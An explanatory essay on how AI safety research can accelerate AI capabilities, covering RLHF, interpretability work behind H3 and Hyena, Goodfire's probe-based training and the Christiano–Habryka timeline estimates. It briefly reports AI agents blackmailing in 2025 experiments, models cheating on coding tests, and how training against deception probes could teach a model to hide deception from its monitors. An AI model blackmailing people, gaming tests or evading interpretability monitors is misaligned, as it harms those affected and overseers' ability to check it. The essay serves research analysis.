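# AI safety research that speeds up AI: how its cost depends on where the risk lies

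## What capability spillover is, and why the location of risk matters

AI safety research aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals that nobody wanted it to have. Some of this research also makes AI a better product, such as work on getting models to follow instructions. After its first round of training, a language model predicts how a text will continue, so a user who asks it to summarise a contract may get additional clauses instead of a summary. Developers can correct this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rated highly. Safety researchers want this because operators cannot control a system that ignores their instructions, and companies want it because customers pay for a model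 that does what they ask. The revenue attracts investment, which pays for larger models, so powerful AI may arrive earlier than it otherwise would, leaving less time to make it safe.

Capability spillover is the part of a safety project's effect that makes AI more capable, more useful or quicker to arrive. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to thinking about existential risk from AI, calls the gains in general ability "capabilities externalities". Researchers use "timelines" to mean how long it will be until AI of a given level exists, so shortening timelines means that such AI arrives sooner. They still dispute how much RLHF shortened timelines.

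Spillover is mainly a worry about empirical safety research, which experiments on existing AI models instead of theorising about future ones. Most safety research is empirical. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a 2026 analysis of papers and blog posts published between 2019 and 2025, used a language model to score 477 of them by how far each central result depended on advanced AI. In 59 of them, about one in eight, the result did not depend on experiments on models. Another 248 needed only small, old or specialised models, and 13 needed a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day.

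That figure of 13 is relevant to the AI company Anthropic's argument that safety research must have access to frontier systems, which it has given as a major reason for its own existence. Building a stronger model in order to study it advances capabilities on purpose, which is a much larger step than advancing them somewhat as a side effect of a safety project. The scores suggest that most published safety work did not need anyone to build a stronger model for it, although the share needing frontier models rises from 2.7% to 7.3% among the most cited quarter. The scores cover only what researchers published, so they cannot show what the field would have found if frontier models had stopped improving.

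### Differential technological development

Concern about the order in which technologies arrive is older than the present AI industry. *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that technologies with large commercial potential are hard to ban, and that for some technologies, such as self-replicating nanobots, a single violation of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies, and called this policy differential technological development. In biology, for instance, it means speeding up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

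Applied to AI, the policy seems to be simply "safety first, capability second". Governments have adopted a milder version. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of an international meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026 to encourage investment in safety research, so that it keeps pace with capabilities. But if some of that research also advances capabilities, extra funding speeds up both.

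A classification by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, who reworked Bostrom's idea into a principle for research funders and regulators, helps explain why one project would do both. Besides technologies that increase risk, they distinguish defensive technologies, which reduce the danger from outside; substitutes, which offer similar benefits at less risk; and safety technologies, which modify the risky technology itself. A vaccine is defensive, and improving it does not make the virus stronger. Most work on making AI models behave well is safety technology. The researcher changes the model, and the change stays in the product along with any side effects.

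Hendrycks and Mazeika describe those side effects with three imaginary models. Model A is the starting point. Model B does better than A on some measure of safety but is no smarter. Model C does better on the same measure and is also smarter. Someone who looks only at the safety measure cannot tell B from C. Their real example is anomaly detection, the ability to flag inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers also tend to detect anomalies better, so a researcher could appear to improve safety just by building a better classifier. Researchers can also improve detection without raising accuracy much, and Hendrycks and Mazeika count only that as a clear gain for safety.

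Truthfulness presents the same difficulty because the word covers several properties. A model can become more truthful by knowing more (accuracy), by expressing the right degree of confidence (calibration), or by reporting what it internally represents as true (honesty). Greater accuracy is a capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty specifically. Capability work can also improve safety. Pretraining, the broad early training that gives a model most of its ability, also makes it more robust to unusual inputs.

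People also disagree about which technologies outside AI are protective. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield. Many analysts feared that the shield, although it looked purely defensive, would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation.

### Two meanings of "capabilities"

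Much of the disagreement about spillover comes from people using "capabilities" in two senses. Hendrycks and Mazeika mean general ability: accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems, and decision-making in typical environments. Others mean anything that makes AI more valuable.

The two senses led to a disagreement in the discussion beneath *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a January 2023 online post about an interview with OpenAI's chief executive. One participant, who used the narrow sense, argued that most research on adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them) has no spillover and, if anything, lowers accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. A critic replied that unreliability is a major obstacle to using AI in many applications, so any robustness work that succeeds in practice makes AI products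 more valuable. They disagreed about honesty research in the same way. The first participant saw no externality from it so far, but the critic pointed out that companies hold products back when models confidently state falsehoods, so honesty research would have a very large commercial effect.

The two disagreed more about terms than about substance. The one who used the narrow sense conceded that safety has commercial value, so safer systems could hasten the danger even if they were no smarter. But this person thought the effect very small compared with that of direct capability research, and argued that anyone determined to avoid it would also have to stop talking about AI risk in public, since such talk draws attention and money to AI. The critic also thought that making products more viable speeds up progress only slightly, and saw this as a reason to stop counting every gain in usefulness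 against safety work.

Researchers can measure spillover in the narrow sense by running standard tests of ability before and after the change. The two senses still overlap. The same participant's list of general capabilities includes "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness", so a method for better instruction-following counts as spillover in both. The distinction matters for tracing consequences, because a smarter model can do new things, including dangerous things and AI research, whereas a model that is merely easier to sell brings powerful AI closer only if the revenue is spent on building it.

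### Putting a price on lost time

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, and advise the more cautious to avoid capabilities externalities altogether. The critic in the 2023 discussion thought this the wrong test. One unit of safety progress with no capability gain, the critic argued, is worth less than ten units of safety with one unit of capability, if both cost the same labour. The critic's alternative was to subtract:

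net value = safety progress − X × acceleration

Acceleration here is how much sooner powerful AI arrives because of the work, and X is the amount of safety progress needed to make up for each month of lost time. If one unit of capability brings powerful AI one month closer, the first project in the critic's comparison has a net value of 1 and the second has a net value of 10 − X. The second is better whenever X is below 9. A rule against all spillover selects the first project whatever X is, and so does ranking projects by their ratio of safety to capability.

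The stricter rule's defender accepted that a better balance is the underlying goal, but doubted that researchers should decide project by project whether a capability gain is worth it. Researchers are uncertain about the effects, work under competitive pressure, and can earn large rewards by making models more powerful. If they can choose X, they can usually find a value that lets their favourite project go ahead. The critic complained that hardly anyone on the cautious side had offered even a rough calculation.

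Both quantities in the expression have to be measured against a baseline. In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Altman says that capabilities and alignment research are "almost the same thing" because progress on each has helped the other. The critic replied that safety should be judged at a given level of capability. Weak systems were never going to kill anyone deliberately, so reaching strong ones faster doesn't improve safety, even if the strong ones make fewer blunders. Safety progress therefore has to mean that a system of a given capability is safer than it would otherwise have been. Acceleration likewise has to be measured against what would have happened without the project. If another team would have published the same method three months later, the project cannot have brought powerful AI forward by more than about three months through that method.

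X need not even be positive. In the same passage that introduced differential technological development, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help against other threats, above all nanotechnology. On that view, an earlier arrival is itself a benefit. Nielsen doubts that many people would now classify work on superintelligence as protective, and points out that it would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. How much harm an earlier arrival does, if any, evidently depends on which danger one has in mind.

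### How the location of risk changes the sum

Two stages of AI development matter for the calculation. Early transformative AI means the first systems that can greatly speed up research or the economy, at roughly human level in the relevant skills. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. According to *The Checklist*, an essay on what succeeding at AI safety will involve, developers could use transformative AI to accelerate AI research and might reach substantially superhuman systems within months or years. If the interval between the two stages stays the same, work that brings the first forward by a month also brings the second forward by a month.

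Catastrophe might come from either stage, and which one it comes from affects both terms of the expression. Safety progress counts only to the extent that it helps with the dangerous system. Experiments on today's models are probably more informative about early transformative AI, which developers may build by similar methods, than about a superintelligence that other AI systems have largely designed. The harm from losing a month also changes, because it depends on what researchers would have done with the month. Some lines of theory may need many steps in sequence, in which case adding researchers would not make up for the lost month. Other work has to wait for models that resemble the dangerous ones, so an extra month before those models exist helps it less.

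The same project can be good or bad on balance depending on where the risk lies, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a project yields 10 units of safety progress on current models and brings powerful AI forward by one month. If the danger lies in early transformative AI, suppose 8 of those units carry over and the lost month does 3 units of harm, for a net value of +5. If the danger lies in superintelligence, suppose only 2 units carry over and the lost month does 6 units of harm, for a net value of −4. Someone unsure which stage is the dangerous one would weight the two results by their probabilities, and with these figures would go ahead only if the early systems had more than a four-in-nine chance of being the source of the catastrophe. Published numerical models use estimates instead of invented numbers, and the estimates differ widely.

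People who place most of the risk in superintelligence tend to conclude that the harm from empirical safety research's spillover outweighs the research's benefits. In their view, making present models more reliable mostly improves systems that posed no catastrophic threat, and it leaves less time to solve the harder problem. They want safety researchers to favour theory and projects with little spillover, withhold some results, and accept slower progress on current models.

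People who place most of the risk in early transformative AI tend to conclude instead that safety teams should choose the projects that reduce risk most and accept a modest speed-up in AI progress. They expect the dangerous systems to be similar to ones that researchers can already test, and the methods that protect against those systems have to be working when they arrive. A researcher who avoided every project with commercial value would give up much of the most relevant work in exchange for a short delay.

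## How results from safety research reach capability research

Safety teams develop training methods, findings about how models work internally, and tests of what models can do, all of which capability researchers can use. A company can also build a larger model partly so that its safety team can study it, in which case the model itself is the gain in capability. These routes differ in how much they add to AI progress and in how well their contribution is documented.

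### Training methods

Training methods reach capability research most directly, because the safety team and the product team often work on the same model. RLHF is the best-known example. A newer one comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which tried to make a model more honest, more cautious and more open to correction. A language model generated realistic conversations on subjects such as medicine, law and business, each designed to test one of fifteen traits, along with criteria for a good answer. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model being trained for meeting those criteria. These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was ordinary material. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of computing power on ordinary material alone.

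The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 tests built by other researchers, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. It also did better on nine of ten evaluations of health and mental-health advice, with especially large gains in factual accuracy. Health scores still rose when Jagadeesh and colleagues removed every health and science conversation from the new data.

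A company that sells a health assistant wants those gains whatever its views on safety. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms, one change to the training data improved both safety and capability. The change needed no extra training compute, so a developer has little reason to leave it out.

### Induction heads, H3 and Hyena

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. It mostly produces published findings, which people with quite different aims can use. The example critics cite most often begins with a discovery about attention, the central mechanism in most language models. These models, called transformers, process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and attention lets each token draw on information from earlier ones. Each attention layer contains several units, called heads, that do this in parallel.

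Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes pairs of attention heads in different layers that work together to continue a pattern. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and "The cat" appears again, these induction heads make the model more likely to continue with "sat on the mat". This works even if the pattern was not in the training data, because the heads copy it from earlier in the text. The paper argues that in both small and large models, induction heads play a major part in in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt.

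Attention compares every token in a text with every other, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models read a text in order while updating a compressed record of what came before, and their computation grows only a little faster than the length. But they were worse at language, and Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the work on induction heads to find out why.

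Fu and colleagues gave small models two artificial exercises. In the first, which they named after induction heads, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the second, associative recall, it had to recall which value belonged to which key. A model with attention scored 100% on both. One existing state space model scored 36% and 86%, and another scored 7% and 78%. Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models, which need less compute than attention, lacked the ability to store a token that appears after a particular event and to compare tokens from different places in the text. They then designed a layer, H3, to do both. One component keeps recent tokens in memory, another holds information for the rest of the sequence, and multiplying their outputs with the input makes the comparisons. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the two exercises.

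The improvement carried over to ordinary text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. H3 reached a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer of similar size and 24.0 for the better of the two older designs. A hybrid that kept just two attention layers reached 19.6, beating the transformer.

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) added harder versions of the recall exercises, which they describe as grounded in interpretability research. They used them to work out which properties of attention a replacement that needed less computation had to keep. The resulting design, Hyena, matched a 335-million-parameter transformer with 20% less computation. On texts of 64,000 tokens, it ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention.

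Interpretability deserves less credit than these figures suggest. It helped with the diagnosis, but associative recall was an established task before anyone had described induction heads, so the designers might have found the same weakness without them. Part of H3's speed also came from a new algorithm for running its layers efficiently on graphics chips, which did not come from interpretability. Other researchers were already trying several ways to reduce the computation that attention requires, as Poli and colleagues note.

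When the two papers alarmed safety researchers in 2023, defenders of interpretability replied that no design inspired by such work had contributed to a state-of-the-art model, and that building extra structure into neural networks usually stops helping as the networks grow. That reply is weaker in 2026. Mamba, a later state space design that shares an author with H3, builds on the H3 layer, and Nvidia's Nemotron-H models use Mamba layers in place of most of their attention layers. Evo 2, a large model of DNA from the Arc Institute, uses descendants of Hyena. None of these is among the most capable general models. The companies that make those models do not publish their architectures, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them uses a descendant of H3.

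Critics also argue, without relying on these two papers, that any general insight into neural networks will probably improve capabilities before safety, because capabilities are easier to improve and far more people work on them. They would prefer interpretability researchers to concentrate on narrower questions, such as how a model represents its values. One answer is that if there are many ways to improve capabilities, one more adds little, while a single workable approach to a hard safety problem could be very valuable. H3 fits the point about capabilities fairly well, but the safety benefit is still mostly a hope, because exploratory interpretability has so far produced few working safety methods too.

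### Interpretability during training

Fu and colleagues used interpretability to diagnose a weakness and then trained their models in the usual way. The AI company Goodfire wants to use interpretability to steer training itself, which it calls intentional design. At present, developers train a model, test it, adjust the data or the rewards, and train again. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes looking at what each training example would change inside the model and choosing which of those changes to keep. For instance, a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate slang learns both the maths and the slang, and Goodfire wants developers to be able to keep only the maths.

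The same control could stop a model from absorbing harmful tendencies that nobody noticed in its data, and could also make training much more efficient. Goodfire expects models to learn from fewer examples when they get feedback in ordinary language, and expects "a dramatically better return to scale". If it is right, the spillover would be far larger than H3's, since the technique could improve almost any model. Goodfire says it is not trying to build a general superintelligence or self-improving AI, but it plans to publish much of its work, which companies with those aims could use. By June 2026 it had released further papers, including one on predicting what a dataset will teach a model before training starts.

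The programme's first demonstration dealt with hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, worked with Gemma, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, in five steps:

1. Gemma writes long answers to factual questions. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picks out the checkable claims and looks them up on the web.
2. The researchers use Gemini's verdicts to train probes, small classifiers that read Gemma's internal activity. One probe locates claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
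3. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma gets a request to reconsider it and can maintain, retract or correct it.
4. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections. The grade, multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance, becomes the reward.
5. Reinforcement learning makes Gemma likelier to produce retractions and corrections that earn a high reward.

A model's internal activity can reveal an error that the model goes on to make. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a company summary of the work, suggests that this may happen because ordinary training rewards fluent, confident answers even when the model has internal signs of doubt. Computing rewards from those signs cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, while using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000.

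The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma, but much of that reduction came from the monitoring and correction added around the model. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and the remaining 13 came from the corrections repairing the claims they addressed. For each correction, the system generated 32 candidates and used the probes to pick the best. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, Gemma already achieved a reduction of around 30%.

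Gemma's general ability hardly changed. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its score on a test of graduate-level science rose from 26.3 to 27.3. There was almost no spillover in the narrow sense of "capabilities", though there was some in the wider sense. The method may matter more than this application. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can easily check answers, as in maths and coding, and Prasad and colleagues offer a reward that is easy to compute for tasks where it can't. They suggest trying the method next on flattery and needlessly long code.

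Training against a detector can also make the detector unreliable. If training penalises a model whenever a probe picks up signs of deception, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer deceiving, or by representing deception in a form that the probe misses. In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, an online discussion of the programme, a critic calls this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique" and warns that optimisation pressure on an interpretability tool eventually degrades it. That would be very bad for safety, because researchers would lose a way of checking the product even as it improved.

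Goodfire addresses this problem by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which reads the text written by the model in training. Training cannot change the copy, so the model can raise its reward only by changing what it writes. It might still learn to write text that fools the probes, which the legibility and relevance scores are partly meant to prevent. Prasad and colleagues later ran the probes on the trained model's own internal activity, and the probes selected successful corrections about as well as before. The researchers concede that further optimisation might change this.

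The result is encouraging, but it comes from one behaviour in one fairly small model after 360 training steps. A more capable model that was hiding something would be a harder test. Goodfire also proposes using some interpretability tools in training and reserving others for a final check. It acknowledges that the most successful current tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so a model that evades detection by one may also evade the others.

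### Tests, and models built for study

To find out whether a model could do something dangerous, testers have to draw out its best performance with better prompts, tools or additional training. Developers can use the same techniques to improve a product's performance. A good test also helps them see which of two training runs worked better.

GPQA, the graduate-level science test on which Gemma's score rose slightly, is an example. Its creators made the questions too hard to answer with a web search so that researchers could run realistic experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. GPQA has since become a standard test of AI ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), for instance, combines it with MMLU to measure how much a model knows.

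Companies also defend building stronger models in order to study them. Altman wrote in 2023 that OpenAI's best safety work "has come from working with our most capable models", and Anthropic makes a similar argument for access to frontier systems. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* scored 477 safety publications, which helps to show where this argument is plausible. The share of work that needed a frontier model was highest, at 8.9%, in control and monitoring, which develops ways to supervise AI systems that may be working against their supervisors. A model too weak to get round the supervision is a poor test of it. In interpretability, 86.5% of the work needed nothing beyond older, smaller or specialised models. The well-known 2025 experiments in which AI agents resorted to blackmail did not need a frontier model either, since DeepSeek-R1, which was behind the leading models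 by then, blackmailed in 79% of trials in the main scenario.

Safety researchers have evidently gained from capability progress, but most did not have to be at the frontier to do so. The share of safety work that did not need frontier models fell from 88% before 2023 to 61% in 2023, after capable chat models arrived. The scores compare each publication with the best models of its time, so a 2025 experiment on a two-year-old model counts as not needing the frontier, even though someone had to build that model first.

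### Measuring spillover

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far published safety tests measure anything other than general ability. The study was led from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and its title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, put all the tests on a common scale, and calculated the weighted combination of scores that differed most between models. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation between models and served as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation, and −1 the reverse order.

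Ordinary capability tests correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so a safety test with that correlation is about as closely tied to capability as another capability test would be. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. In the table, higher scores always mean safer behaviour.

| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (used in oversight research) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
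| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Graduate-level science (used in oversight research) | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Resisting human-written prompts that try to bypass safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Avoiding unethical acts in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.53 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
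| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety tests correlated strongly with model ability. Most of these tests measure what a model knows, while tests of how it tends to behave had low or negative correlations with ability. The correlation for WMDP was strongly negative because the test counts dangerous knowledge as unsafe, and more capable models know more.

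A high correlation is a reason to discount a rising safety score, because the score would probably have risen with larger models anyway. It also suggests that safety researchers should work on something else, since the problem may shrink without them. A high correlation therefore reduces the term for safety progress in the expression for net value. It is much weaker evidence about acceleration, because comparing different models cannot isolate the effect of any one project.

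The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, penalises a model both for misjudging its confidence and for being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Across models, it correlates with accuracy at 0.96, but a researcher can improve a single model's score by correcting its overconfidence without making it any more accurate. That project has no spillover in the narrow sense. Resistance to jailbreaks shows no positive correlation with ability, but work on it may still have spillover in the wider sense.

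Later studies have examined similar questions with other tests and newer models. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether models state things they do not believe under pressure. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and at −0.60 with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality. Both results support the 2024 finding that a model can know more without behaving better.

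These correlations can change greatly with the scoring method and the number of models tested. Wang and colleagues examined a test in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Across 20 models, the correlation with MMLU was 0.76 under the test's official scoring, but 0.16 when they counted only how often a model recognised harmless records as harmless. With just nine models, that second correlation had been 0.85. The 2024 study used 26 models, several of them from the same families, so its individual correlations deserve some caution too.

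Safety may not be a single quantity. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed up to 192 models on eight safety tests and found three largely separate traits: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of requests whose harm depends on context. Stricter models also refused more harmless requests. However, *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found that scores for 37 alignment behaviours do share a general factor. If the first result is closer to the truth, anyone who subtracts lost time from "safety progress" has to say which kind of safety they mean.

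Controlled comparisons, such as those by Jagadeesh and colleagues and by Prasad and colleagues, measure spillover more directly, but they show only what a method does to one model. Estimating how many months the method brought powerful AI forward also requires knowing which other developers adopted it, how much more they invested as a result, and how soon they would have found something similar on their own.

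## How much sooner AI arrived because of RLHF

In early 2023, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka tried to estimate those unknowns for RLHF. Christiano had helped develop the method and led the OpenAI team that applied it to language models. Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. Christiano thought that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka thought eight to sixteen. They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF.

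### Why safety researchers developed RLHF

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results, so someone has to specify what counts as good. In a video game, the score is enough. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave two harder examples, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A programmer who writes a rough definition of success for such a task will often get a robot that meets the definition without doing the job. Christiano and his colleagues linked this difficulty to the wider worry that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from ours.

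People can often recognise a good result they can't define. But reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to rate all of it would cost too much. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict people's judgements and used its predictions as the reward. Raters watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

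The basic idea already existed. Christiano and colleagues list ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, and describe their own contribution as making it work with deep neural networks on much more complex tasks. They also saw uses beyond safety, and expected that a solution would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL".

Christiano gave his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He expected RLHF to run into trouble with very capable systems because people would struggle to judge the consequences of their actions. The remedies that interested him, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also relied on learning from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to considered that impractical, so they had little interest in the deeper problems. He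 wanted to show that the simple version worked so that people would start working on those problems.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

Christiano built a prototype that applied RLHF to language models in 2017, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. A larger team at OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and OpenAI's alignment team later used the method to make GPT-3 follow customers' instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

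1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score.
3. The model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model to earn higher scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the model produced in step 1.

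The reward model works like the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

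The resulting model, InstructGPT, came in three sizes. Raters preferred the answers of the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion, so the new training improved answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 got a prompt with worked examples. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

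InstructGPT was not obviously smarter than GPT-3. RLHF lowered its scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, and the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training. The spillover into capabilities was therefore small if the term covers only the model's underlying ability, but very large if it also covers how useful the model is. Ouyang and colleagues thought it was good for safety that the loss was so small, because developers may refuse to adopt a safety technique that makes their models worse.

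ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) reports that it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, but started from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series and used conversations in place of single instructions. Human trainers wrote both sides of sample dialogues, then ranked alternative replies. OpenAI let anyone use ChatGPT for free, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

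### The arithmetic

In his post, published that same month, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", since imitating good examples worked nearly as well. Habryka replied that he was baffled, because he saw RLHF as almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He wrote that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities.

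When Christiano called this unreasonable, Habryka checked the figure against a series of guesses:

- Total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion, counting internal spending by large technology companies.
- Investment varies by about 50% between years, which is $100–250 billion.
- Half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, depends on which products succeed.
- ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8–20% of the part that depends on products, which seemed plausible for the most successful AI product so far.

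The $10 billion is an input to the calculation, which tests whether that number is too big to believe. Another participant thought the total was inflated and guessed that the major companies would spend a combined $50 billion or so. If that guess and Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups were both right, the $10 billion would be nearly 7% of the total.

Christiano originally objected that many other things had also affected investment, including OpenAI, the success of transformers and decisions by Google's leaders, and that Habryka's way of assigning credit would attribute far more investment to these causes than the actual total. He withdrew part of this objection because the effects of independent causes combine by their squares. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each account for $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Once he saw how broadly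 Habryka defined AI investment, he was willing to accept the $10 billion figure, which is 2–5% of the total.

Christiano then estimated how much time the extra spending would save. If progress is proportional to spending, an extra 2–5% for one year would save 1 to 2.5 weeks. He guessed that a one-year increase would save less than a week, and that an increase in total investment not limited to one year would save one or two weeks. He said that diminishing returns, the supply of skilled people and how fast investment was already growing could change the answer. Overall, he thought that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

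Habryka thought this money would do more harm than most AI investment because more of it would go directly towards artificial general intelligence, so he gave it three to five times the usual weight. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that weight gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks also includes a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. He later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half because of how fast it had gained users. If the speed-up grew by the same proportion, it would be 12–24 weeks.

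| | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | $10 billion (guess) | Accepts Habryka's figure |
| Total AI investment in 2023 | $200–500 billion (guess) | Accepts Habryka's figure |
| Weight on the extra money | 3–5 (guess) | None |
| Speed-up from ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks, later raised by half | 1–4 weeks (guess) |
| Share due to RLHF | At least half (guess) | Small, no figure given |

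Nobody measured any of these inputs. The weighting accounts for much of the gap between the two answers but has the weakest support. Habryka derived it from an earlier view that AI applications speed up progress a tenth as much per dollar as research aimed at general intelligence, a figure he said he had "randomly guessed".

If RLHF deserves at least half the credit, Habryka's original range implies that it brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano gave his only figure for the research itself in a footnote he added much later. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. These two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is between four and five days.

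Habryka worried less about how many weeks sooner AI arrived than about ChatGPT drawing in Microsoft and Google. He considered both companies less careful than the existing leaders and more likely to obstruct regulation. Christiano agreed that new entrants might matter more than the change in timelines.

### Would supervised training have done as well?

Christiano believed that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues. He thought people were impressed because a capable model was suddenly free and easy to talk to, and few had noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. Habryka thought that enough good dialogues would have been much harder to produce, and that imitation would have given OpenAI less control over what the model said, especially on controversial subjects.

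The InstructGPT experiments provide the cleanest available comparison, and it supports Habryka's view. Raters preferred the full version, which added RLHF, to the version with supervised fine-tuning alone in 73% of comparisons. However, the supervised version was trained on only one collection of human-written answers, and OpenAI could have done more with supervised training.

The participants in the 2023 discussion relied more on two commercial models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers from its models that reviewers had rated most highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. One developer who used the models most days noticed a big jump from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less obvious one from there to text-davinci-003. Someone else had found text-davinci-002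 unimpressive in conversation and could tell within a day that ChatGPT was better.

These impressions don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The jump to text-davinci-002 also involved a better underlying model, and OpenAI may have changed the data between the two later versions. More importantly, text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings. A small difference between it and its successor suggests that the reinforcement learning algorithm added little, but the ratings may still have mattered a lot.

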